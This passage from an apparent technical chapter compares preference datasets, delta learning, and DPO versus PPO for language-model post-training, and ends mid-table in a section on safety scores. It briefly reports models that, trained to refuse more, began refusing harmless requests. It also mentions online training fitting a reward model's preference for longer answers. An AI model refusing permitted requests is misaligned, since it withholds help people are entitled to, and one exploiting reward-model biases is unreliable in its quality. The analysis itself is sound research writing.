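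A newer human-labelled dataset did better. HelpSteer3 came out in 2025 and covers more tasks and languages. The study groups 12 of its benchmarks into two leaderboards, on which HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback did about equally well:

| Dataset | Llama, leaderboard 1 | Llama, leaderboard 2 | Qwen, leaderboard 1 | Qwen, leaderboard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 63.0 | 37.6 | 64.9 | 46.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.3 | 38.2 | 66.2 | 47.7 |
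| HelpSteer3 | 63.5 | 39.2 | 65.7 | 47.4 |

The HelpSteer3 runs used the training settings of the dataset's creators, so this comparison is not controlled either. It still suggests that HelpSteer2 did poorly more because of the dataset itself and how the study used it than because human labels are generally weak.

The study also checked the labels against a reward model's scores. The two matched on only 70–80% of pairs in each of Tülu 3, the ORPO mix, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Djuhera and colleagues treat the remaining pairs as probably mislabelled, but some may be close calls where either choice is reasonable. The reward model is also not fully independent of these datasets, since its training data included UltraFeedback. Still, the rate of disagreement was similar for the human-labelled set and the mostly AI-labelled ones.

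Removing the disputed pairs improved the results. The researchers combined all five datasets, kept pairs with clear prompts and labels that matched the reward model's scores, and then added back some pairs from the task types this filtering had reduced. The resulting dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from Tülu 3 and under 2% from HelpSteer2. It beat the full Tülu 3 dataset on all eight models, by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. A similar mixture made without the label check scored below Tülu 3 on both Llama and Qwen, and the label check alone was not enough to beat Tülu 3 either. Applying the label check to HelpSteer3 raised the average score by 0.7 points on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen, so an AI check can also improve human-labelled data, as Xu and colleagues had found with older datasets.

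### Preference data in open models from 2025 and 2026

The recent open recipes for Olmo 3 (2025) and Amazon's Rufus-Air (2026) used no newly collected human preference labels, which shows that a competitive model no longer needs them. However, people were still producing open preference labels in 2025 for HelpSteer3.

Some developers also use a method that needs no preference pairs. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores every token of it. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, gives this score for token $a_t$:

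$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Suppose the model begins its answer to the bleach question with the token "Ammonia", which has a probability of 0.3 under the model and 0.6 under the teacher. The score is $\log 2$, or 0.69, so training makes that opening more likely. If the model instead opens with "Sorry", which has a probability of 0.2 under the model and 0.05 under the teacher, the score is −1.39 and training makes the refusal less likely. This method scores every token, whereas a preference label records only which of two whole answers was preferred.

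Lambert lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with new forms of distillation. Human preference labels could still have been used at another stage or in the teacher's training.

According to Lambert, academic work has found that synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The academic finding and the companies' view could both be right, because the companies can pay people to compare answers from their newest models, whereas the human-labelled datasets in open experiments are often small or old. No public experiment has compared a company's private human labels with the best synthetic data.

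## Which part of a preference pair produces the gain

Preference datasets differ in their prompts, answers and labels, so comparing whole datasets cannot show which of these made UltraFeedback so useful. Other experiments vary one part of the preference pair at a time, mostly using DPO on models with about 8 billion parameters.

### Changing the judge or corrupting the labels

Lambert and colleagues had five models rate the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then ran DPO on each set of ratings. The average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o as the judge, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. A developer could evidently replace GPT-4o with an open model and lose very little. But all five are capable models that probably agreed on most pairs, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of much worse labels.

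The instructions to the judge may matter more than the choice of judge. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, changed how it rated answers to the same prompts, and trained Tülu 3's 8B SFT model on equal numbers of pairs. The model's average score rose from 34.0 to 43.5 when the judge used a short prompt to score each answer separately, but only to 40.3 when it compared answers two at a time with detailed guidelines and explanations. The ratings also determined which answers went into the pairs, so the simpler method may have picked better answers as well as labelled them better. Lee and colleagues found detailed instructions helpful for labelling summaries, so the best prompt probably depends on the task and the labeller.

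Studies that deliberately corrupt labels test larger differences. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports DPO runs that trained a 2.8B model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The table shows how often the trained model ranked a pair correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Share of labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
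| Depending on answer length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

Reversing a fifth of the labels at random made almost no difference, while reversing a tenth of them based on length removed most of what the model had learned. When errors follow a pattern, the model learns that pattern, but random errors mostly cancel out. If 20 labels in 100 are wrong at random, the other 80 still push the model in the right direction.

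However, a model that ranks pairs more accurately does not always write better answers. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), adding label noise slightly improved one model's accuracy at ranking pairs but lowered its win rate. In AlpacaFarm, training on labels with a quarter reversed at random produced an assistant no better than the SFT model. Label noise may therefore harm finished assistants more than the table suggests.

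### Choosing the prompts

Lambert and colleagues found that increasing the number of distinct prompts helps, but adding more pairs from the same prompts does not. This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should label one pair for each of many prompts. They also compared 100,000 prompts the model had already seen during SFT with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, and the best mixture included both kinds.

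Prompts aimed at a particular skill did not always improve it. Synthetic prompts about following precise instructions raised the score on that skill, but similar sets for mathematics and coding did not raise scores on those skills and slightly lowered the average score.

Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the source of its prompts and trained a model on each part. About 10,000 prompts from UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, raised the average score from 56.8 to 58.6. About 20,000 from ShareGPT raised it only to 57.9, but gave the best score for instruction following. The full dataset scored 61.0, higher than any of its parts. This may be partly because each source did best in at least one category, but the full dataset was also much larger than any part.

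He and colleagues selected prompts by how much scores varied across different models' answers. Prompts with little variation worked best, giving results 2.2 points higher than prompts that two language models had rated as high quality. Choosing prompts this way also makes the paired answers closer in quality, so the gain is not purely an effect of the prompts.

### Improving the better answer or the worse one

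Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, collected five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them from best to worst. They then trained Tülu 3's 8B SFT model on different combinations. These are the results with UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs:

| Better answer | Worse answer | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 |
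| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 76.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 77.0 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 77.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 76.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 76.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 76.0 |

Improving the better answer raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by up to 10.7 points, while changing the worse answer moved it by at most 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the better answer largely determines the result. Their table also shows, though they do not stress it, that pairs of two poor answers (low over worst) produced more than half of the total gain on AlpacaEval 2.

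A better preferred answer also widens the gap in quality between it and the rejected answer, so the team ran a further test to separate the two effects. Higher-quality preferred answers added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only about 1 point when the preferred answers were held constant.

Much of the gain on open-ended requests came from the best answers alone. More SFT on those answers brought the AlpacaEval 2 score to 35.8, while DPO, which pairs them with worse answers, reached 36.5. DPO led by more on TruthfulQA (about 5 points) and IFEval (about 3). Sharma and colleagues had also found that imitating strong answers could match AI feedback when GPT-4 was the judge.

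He and colleagues also found that the quality of the preferred answer matters. When score gaps were similar, training on pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 on a 0-to-9 scale beat training on pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less by 9.4 points on average. The size of the gap mattered more in their results than in those of Pan and colleagues. A gap of 2 or 3 worked best, beating a gap of 1 by 1.3 points and gaps of 4 or more by 5.4 points.

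The most obvious contrasts may not be the most useful for training a reward model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of pairs in which the preferred answer is the best of several samples. Drawing more samples makes each comparison clearer but leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers, which the reward model also has to rank. The paper recommends many samples when labels are scarce and fewer when labels are plentiful. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) suggests generating many answers and paying people to label only the most informative pairs. In its experiments, this made better use of a fixed number of labels than common ways of choosing pairs.

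### Including the model's own answers

Preference pairs can include on-policy answers, which come from the model being trained. Lambert and colleagues found that adding such answers raised the average score over using only other models' answers. In Pan and colleagues' tests, when the preferred answers were good, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 but lowered the TruthfulQA score by about 2 points. When the preferred answers were poor, the same change raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

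He et al. got the best results by pairing one of the model's own answers with one from another model, where either could be the better answer. This scored 1.4 points higher than using only other models' answers and 2.6 points higher than using only the model's own. When the model's own answer was always the worse one, the average on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9. When it was always the better one, the average was 23.4. He et al. suspect that the model learned to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of which answer was better.

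### Whether the findings on answer quality conflict

Ivison and colleagues concluded that the choice of preferred and rejected answers matters more than the quality of the answers, which seems to contradict both later studies. They divided the models that had written UltraFeedback's answers into strong, middling and weak groups, and built 10,000 pairs from each. Training on these pairs gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model, so answers from the strong models were no more useful than answers from the weak ones.

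The results are compatible, because this experiment did not hold the gap constant. The strong group included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose average ratings differed by only 0.02 on a five-point scale, so many of its pairs probably had little contrast. That could have cancelled the benefit of better answers. All three gains were also small, so any difference between them would be hard to detect. The experiment did not vary the labels, so it cannot show that labels matter more than answers.

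The choice of benchmark explains some of the remaining difference. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, a judge-scored test on which a model can gain by adopting the style of the preferred answers. Only two of Ivison and colleagues' 11 benchmarks work this way. Pan and colleagues have the better evidence that answer quality matters for open-ended requests, but their low-over-worst result shows that a pair can be useful without containing a good answer.

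### How two weak answers can improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* extends this idea by using preferred answers from a model no better than the one being trained. A smaller model from the same family writes the rejected answers, and nobody judges the pairs.

The bleach question shows how this can work. Suppose the model being trained, the student, mentions ammonia in 80% of its answers, the larger teacher in 60% and the smaller teacher in 30%. In 42% of pairs only the larger teacher mentions ammonia, so the label favours mentioning it. In 12% only the smaller teacher does, so the label favours leaving it out. The remaining pairs carry no information on this point. On balance the labels favour mentioning ammonia, even though many of them are useless or wrong.

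SFT on the larger teacher's answers would pull the student down towards 60%. Pan and colleagues derive what DPO would produce instead if training ran to completion:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected answers take the form $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the student before training. With $\beta$ at 1, answers that mention ammonia get a weight of $0.8\times 0.6/0.3 = 1.6$, and answers that omit it get $0.2\times 0.4/0.7 = 0.11$. The student would then mention ammonia in 93% of its answers, more often than either teacher does and more often than it did before training.

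The preferred answers do set a limit when the rejected answers come from the student itself. The formula then gives weights of $0.8\times 0.6/0.8 = 0.6$ and $0.2\times 0.4/0.2 = 0.4$, so the student ends up at 60%, as it would after imitation. Pan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, sampling new rejected answers from the student throughout training, and got almost the same results as with SFT. Delta learning can do better because its rejected answers are worse than the student's.

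A simple experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* confirms the effect. A Llama model normally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. In each training pair, the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. SFT on the preferred answers reduced the model's average to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading, because the pairs favored more headings without setting a limit. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

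### Delta learning in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The same researchers then rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data without a judge. They kept its prompts and its SFT model, but always treated an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred to one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised the SFT model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original data, whose GPT-4o labels had cost about $10,000, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o rated the preferred answers in the original data 4.44 out of 5 and those in the new data 3.98.

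To find out which pairs work, the researchers tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The student's scores rose with the average quality gap between preferred and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Gains were smaller when the preferred answers were much weaker than the student's own, but improving them beyond the student's level added little. Pairing the 72B model with the 14B or 32B model made the student worse. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than the student's, training the student away from the rejected one suppresses good behaviour.

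The *Olmo 3* team applied this idea by having the tiny Qwen3 0.6B write the rejected answers, which widened the gap between them and Qwen3 32B's answers without requiring a stronger teacher. These pairs do not work equally well in every model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using them to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. DPO at first lowered its benchmark accuracy below the SFT model's, although the same recipe had not done so with a conventional model. After the developers turned off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the subnetworks, DPO improved the model's helpfulness without harming its reasoning.

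### When the model learns style instead of quality

Pairing the same two models every time has a drawback. The larger model may differ from the smaller one in style as well as quality, and the label rewards both differences. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature $f$ predicts which answer is preferred:

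$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|p_f(\theta_c) - p_f(\theta_r)\big|$$

The two values of $p_f$ are how often the preferred model $\theta_c$ and the rejected model $\theta_r$ show the feature. The preferred model mentions ammonia in 60% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%, so mentioning ammonia predicts the label 65% of the time. If the larger teacher uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points predict the label 80% of the time. Bullet points would then be the better predictor, however many pairs are collected from the same two models.

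Curci and colleagues found such clues in real pairs. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of cases, while in a dataset built from many models and labelled by a judge, the preferred answer was longer in 55%. When they trained a small Olmo 2 model on both kinds of data, the many-model dataset raised its average score by 4.8 points, but datasets built from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other models also did worse with data from a single pair. Using nine models to write the answers, still without a judge, gave better results than single pairs for three of the four models tested, but the gains were well below those from the judge-labelled data.

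This is a serious challenge to delta learning, but it does not isolate the value of a judge, because the judge-labelled dataset also had different answers. The earlier positive results also extend beyond Tülu 3. On Olmo 2 7B, pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B matched a judge-labelled dataset, averaging 55.0 compared with 54.8. Curci and colleagues used different pairs of models and mostly smaller or older students, and it is unclear which difference matters. They report that the Olmo 3 developers found judge labels and size-based labels complementary.

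### How much depends on judging each pair

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* provides the most direct test. It paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B and labelled them in two ways, either by always preferring the larger model's response or by having GPT-4o choose. The two methods agreed on 80.5% of pairs. Training on the rule's labels gave an average score of 63.4, compared with 62.9 for GPT-4o's labels and 57.2 for SFT. On these benchmarks, the average gain of about 6 points required no judgement of individual pairs, and using GPT-4o's judgement did not increase it. On TruthfulQA, however, training on GPT-4o's labels gave 62.4, compared with 57.7 for the rule.

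The rule of preferring the larger model's answer can work without being very accurate. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* compares these size-based labels with known correct answers. In most pairs, both answers were wrong. When only one was right, the larger model had written it about two thirds of the time on reasoning tasks and 84–89% of the time on agent tasks. Pairing models from the same family doesn't always help, since one pairing of a 7B model with a 3B model made the student worse.

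Even correctness may not be the main thing a model learns from such pairs. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), an 8B model was trained on a 4B model's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. Its score rose from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0 whether the preferred and rejected solutions were right or wrong, even when a wrong solution was preferred to a right one. These gains are small enough that chance could explain some of them. The overall direction of the labels still matters. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model, its average score rose by 0.4 points, but it fell by 0.7 when the labels were reversed.

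Delta learning therefore replaces thousands of judgements with the single judgement that the larger model is better. That judgement comes from earlier evaluations, some of which relied on people, and it holds only for qualities that improve with model size. If the larger model refuses the bleach question more often than the smaller one, delta learning will teach the student to refuse it too. It also cannot rank two answers from the same model. In both cases, a person, a judge model or a checking program has to examine the answers.

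## What the training algorithm contributes when the data are the same

Most experiments on individual parts of a preference pair used DPO, while OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO. If one team trains on human labels with PPO and another trains on synthetic pairs with DPO, the algorithm could explain the difference between their results. In theory the algorithm should not matter, because Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective that PPO maximizes.

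### How DPO follows from the reinforcement learning objective

That objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, some algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] \;=\; \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*], \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

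$Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible answers $y$, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose the SFT model gives only two answers to the bleach question, the useful answer, A, 80% of the time and the refusal, B, 20% of the time. A's score is 1.5, B's is 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. The weights are $0.8\times e^{1.5}=3.59$ and $0.2\times e^{0.5}=0.33$, so the best policy gives A 92% of the time.

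A real model can write far too many answers for anyone to compute $Z(x)$. PPO therefore works towards $\pi^*$ by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

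$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

In the example, the two logarithms are 0.135 and −0.865. They differ by 1, the original gap between the scores, so the predicted preference for A is again 73%. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy until these predictions fit the labels.

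PPO and DPO reach the same policy if preferences really follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs are plentiful and cover every answer the model might give, the models are flexible enough to fit the preferences, and training finds the best solution. Real training falls short of these conditions, so the results can differ because PPO learns from new answers that the model generates, while DPO learns from a fixed set. Suppose the model starts to warn, wrongly, that mixing baking soda with bleach is dangerous, and no preference pair contains this warning. PPO samples the answer and a good reward model gives it a low score, but nothing in DPO's data directly discourages it. If the reward model wrongly gives the answer a high score, however, PPO will reinforce the mistake.

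### PPO and DPO on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13B SFT model with both algorithms on five of their preference datasets, using the cut-down versions of the larger ones. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the pairs and then reused their prompts. The table shows average benchmark scores, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
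| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO by a statistically significant 0.7 points on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. Single datasets account for much of these differences. Nearly all of the safety lead came from Chatbot Arena, where PPO reduced safety less than DPO did, and most of the reasoning lead came from Nectar. In truthfulness, PPO scored 8 points below DPO when trained on Nectar but 2.2 points above it when trained on UltraFeedback.

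The coding result is more consistent, with PPO ahead on all five datasets. Part of that lead comes from DPO lowering the coding score below the SFT model's 45.1 on three datasets, to as low as 39.0, while PPO's score always stayed above 45.1. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

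A lead of 0.7 points is small enough for minor details to matter. When the team sped up PPO by generating answers in batches of 512 instead of 64, training time fell from 60 hours to 12 and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. The run with batches of 64 used the same setup as the UltraFeedback run in the table, which scored 62.2. The two scores reported for that setup therefore differ by 0.5 points, almost as much as the difference between the two algorithms.

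Better reward models did little to improve PPO's results. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised the UltraFeedback average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better arithmetic. Training the 13B reward model on a mixture four times as large, which included human-labelled pairs, raised its score on a test of reward models from 61.0 to 79.8, but the assistant trained with it did slightly worse, at 61.6.

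### Cost and settings in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues compared the algorithms again while developing Tülu 3, using the same prompts and preference data for both. PPO scored about the same as DPO or slightly lower. It took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers with several GPUs each), while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used roughly 14 times as much computing time. The team tried several penalties for PPO but trained the reward model only once and did not tune it. They acknowledge that more tuning might have raised PPO's score, so the result is better evidence about which algorithm needs less computing time than about which produces the better model.

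The Tülu 3 team also tested how much the settings matter. They trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback with several algorithms, including length-normalized DPO, which replaces the DPO score with

$$s_\theta(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This stops long answers from counting for more simply because they contain more tokens. It also changes the scale of $\beta$, so suitable values are well above the usual 0.1 or less. The three length-normalized runs shown here used the same learning rate.

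| Training on UltraFeedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO, β = 2, three passes | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO, β = 5, three passes | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO, β = 5, one pass | 57.3 |
| Standard DPO, one setting | 55.2 |
| PPO, two settings | 54.5 and 55.5 |

With one algorithm and one dataset, the scores varied by 10.5 points. Two teams training on identical pairs, one for one pass and the other for three, could have reported results 3.9 points apart. The second team would have concluded that UltraFeedback, the best of the 14 datasets in the earlier comparison, makes a model worse. If the teams had used different datasets, the gap would have looked like an effect of the data. The learning-rate test that reversed the ranking of two Tülu 3 mixtures shows that this can happen in practice.

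The table also isn't a fair comparison of the algorithms. The team tried six settings for length-normalized DPO, two for PPO and one for standard DPO, so length-normalized DPO had more chances to get a high score.

The best $\beta$ may also depend on the pairs. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reviews several methods that adjust $\beta$ during training, including one that sets it according to the quality of the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues were too optimistic in presenting DPO as needing no significant tuning.

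### Fresh answers or a fixed set

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and their source of answers. To separate the two, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often DPO received new answers. Training started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and one reward model chose the best and worst of several answers to each prompt. The offline version used only answers from the model before training. The online version used answers from the current model at every update, and the semi-online version used answers from a copy of the model that was refreshed every few updates.

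They also tested GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that rewards each answer by how far its score exceeds the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o judged the answers to the two sets of open-ended requests. The mathematics scores come from separate models trained on problems with checkable answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
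| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| Online GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 23 points on AlpacaEval 2, 12 on Arena-Hard and 5 on Math500. Changing the loss from DPO to GRPO made much less difference. The reported advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO may therefore come mostly from using answers the model generates during training, which DPO can also do.

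Some of the gain on open-ended requests may come from fitting the reward model's biases rather than from better answers. Answers grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, although the team corrected for length when selecting checkpoints, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for it. Online training on ordinary chat requests reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

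Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for PPO on AlpacaEval 2, 3.4 points on average, even though PPO also uses fresh answers. One likely reason is that DPO could learn from answers in UltraFeedback that were better than its own model would write, while the offline answers in the Lanchantin experiment all came from the starting model. The reward models and base models also differed, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much each factor contributed.

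Online training is easier with labels that are available immediately. A person cannot judge new answers at every update, but a reward model or a judge model can. Human labels can still guide online training through a reward model, as in InstructGPT, or through new comparisons every week, as in Llama 2. Comparing human labels used offline with AI labels used online would mix the effect of the AI labels' quality with the effect of their speed.

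### Getting more from the same labels

New answers do not add any information about what people prefer if a reward model trained on the original pairs does all the labelling. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, asked why they help anyway. They relabelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs with a reward model that stood in for human judgement, and used the same model to score the results. They then trained a 2.8B model in three ways:

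- **Offline DPO** on the original pairs won 63.3% of comparisons, averaged over those with the SFT model's answers and those with the dataset's preferred answers.
- **Iterative DPO** first trained a second reward model on the same pairs, then used it to label the assistant's new answers in three rounds. It won 72.7%, but was still behind offline DPO after the second round.
- **DPO with soft labels** kept the original answers and blended each label with the second reward model's estimated probability. It won 68.0%.

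The third method closed half of the gap without any new answers. A separate reward model evidently learned the preferences better than DPO's policy did, even though both started from the same SFT model and were trained on the same pairs. In a further test with randomly reversed labels, the policy could memorize the errors but the reward model could not. Zhang and colleagues suggest the reward model could not because its output layer is much simpler.

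Label noise changed which algorithm did better. With 30% of labels reversed, iterative DPO was still ahead, winning 54.4% of its comparisons while offline DPO won 49.1%. With 45% reversed, which is close to random labelling, iterative DPO won only 11.3% and offline DPO won 37.6%. The reward model used in iterative DPO had become unreliable, and each round trained the assistant on more of that model's mistakes. A noisy set of human labels and a consistent set of AI labels might therefore suit different algorithms. The simulated preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the errors were random, so these percentages may not carry over to real annotators.

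### Rankings that change with the model and the task

No training algorithm is best in every setting. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs with shared code on Qwen 2.5 models, using grade-school mathematics problems and preference pairs made from the models' own answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online method similar to GRPO scored 58.0% on new grade-school problems, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. At 0.5 billion, DPO scored slightly higher than the online method. On the harder MATH benchmark, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another.

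At 1.5 billion parameters, none of the DPO variants Li tested was significantly better than the original. SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model, was 11.5 points worse than the original, yet it came first at 7 billion. Li lists a single $\beta$ of 0.1, whereas the Tülu 3 team ran SimPO at 2 and 10, so SimPO's poor result on the small model may partly reflect an unsuitable setting. Using the same settings for every algorithm makes runs easier to compare, but it can still favour one algorithm.

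The effect of DPO also depends on the starting model. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a Qwen model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF won 46.9% of comparisons with the original instruction-tuned model when DPO started from that model, and 82.0% when it started from an SFT version. SFT alone had already reached 79.0%, so most of the gain came from SFT, and reporting only the 82.0% would overstate what the preference labels contributed. With a Gemma model, DPO after SFT reached only 54.2%.

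### How much of a result to credit to the data

Ivison and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on the same datasets, which helps explain differences between runs that changed both the data and the algorithm. DPO on the synthetic UltraFeedback pairs scored 61.0, while PPO on the human-labelled HH-RLHF pairs scored 57.9. PPO did at least as well as DPO on both datasets, so the algorithm cannot explain the 3.1-point gap. The gap must come from the datasets, which differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels.

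PPO trained on UltraFeedback beat DPO trained on HH-RLHF by 4.4 points. Switching from DPO to PPO added 0.1 points on HH-RLHF and 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, so the dataset accounts for 3.2 to 4.3 points of the gap.

If RLHF on human labels beats DPO on synthetic data by only a point or two, the result is weak evidence for human labels, since PPO can gain that much over DPO on identical pairs. Even a large lead may come from PPO's use of fresh answers if the DPO run used only answers its starting model generated before training. If DPO on synthetic data beats RLHF, the result is stronger evidence for the synthetic data, provided the RLHF run was well tuned. PPO has more parts that can be badly set up, including the reward model, and a poor PPO run can hide the value of good human labels.

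Training on each of two datasets with both DPO and PPO, and tuning all four runs, would separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues came close with HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the two datasets on which they tuned both algorithms. All five of their datasets ranked in the same order under DPO and PPO, and the gap between the best and worst dataset was 6.3 points with either algorithm.

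## Refusals and harmlessness learned from human demonstrations and labels

Human labels can make an assistant less safe. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train their 13B SFT model on votes from Chatbot Arena visitors, its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3. With a newer release of the votes, it fell to 58.1. Other developers used human labels to make models refuse more, and some of those models started refusing harmless requests. How to interpret these results as evidence about human data depends on which behaviour each safety score measures.

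### What a safety score measures

An assistant should refuse to help with a burglary, avoid writing slurs even when the prompt leads towards them, and answer safety questions such as what not to mix with bleach. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a model that refuses every request would never help a burglar or write a slur, but it would be useless.

The safety score that Ivison and colleagues report averages two tests. ToxiGen gives the model hateful text about particular groups to continue, and a classifier measures how often the continuation is toxic. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, and GPT-4 decides whether each answer is a refusal. The XSTest score is

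$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's refusals that were correct and $R$ is the share of the unsafe prompts that it refused. Three invented models show how much this number can conceal:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) | $F_1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
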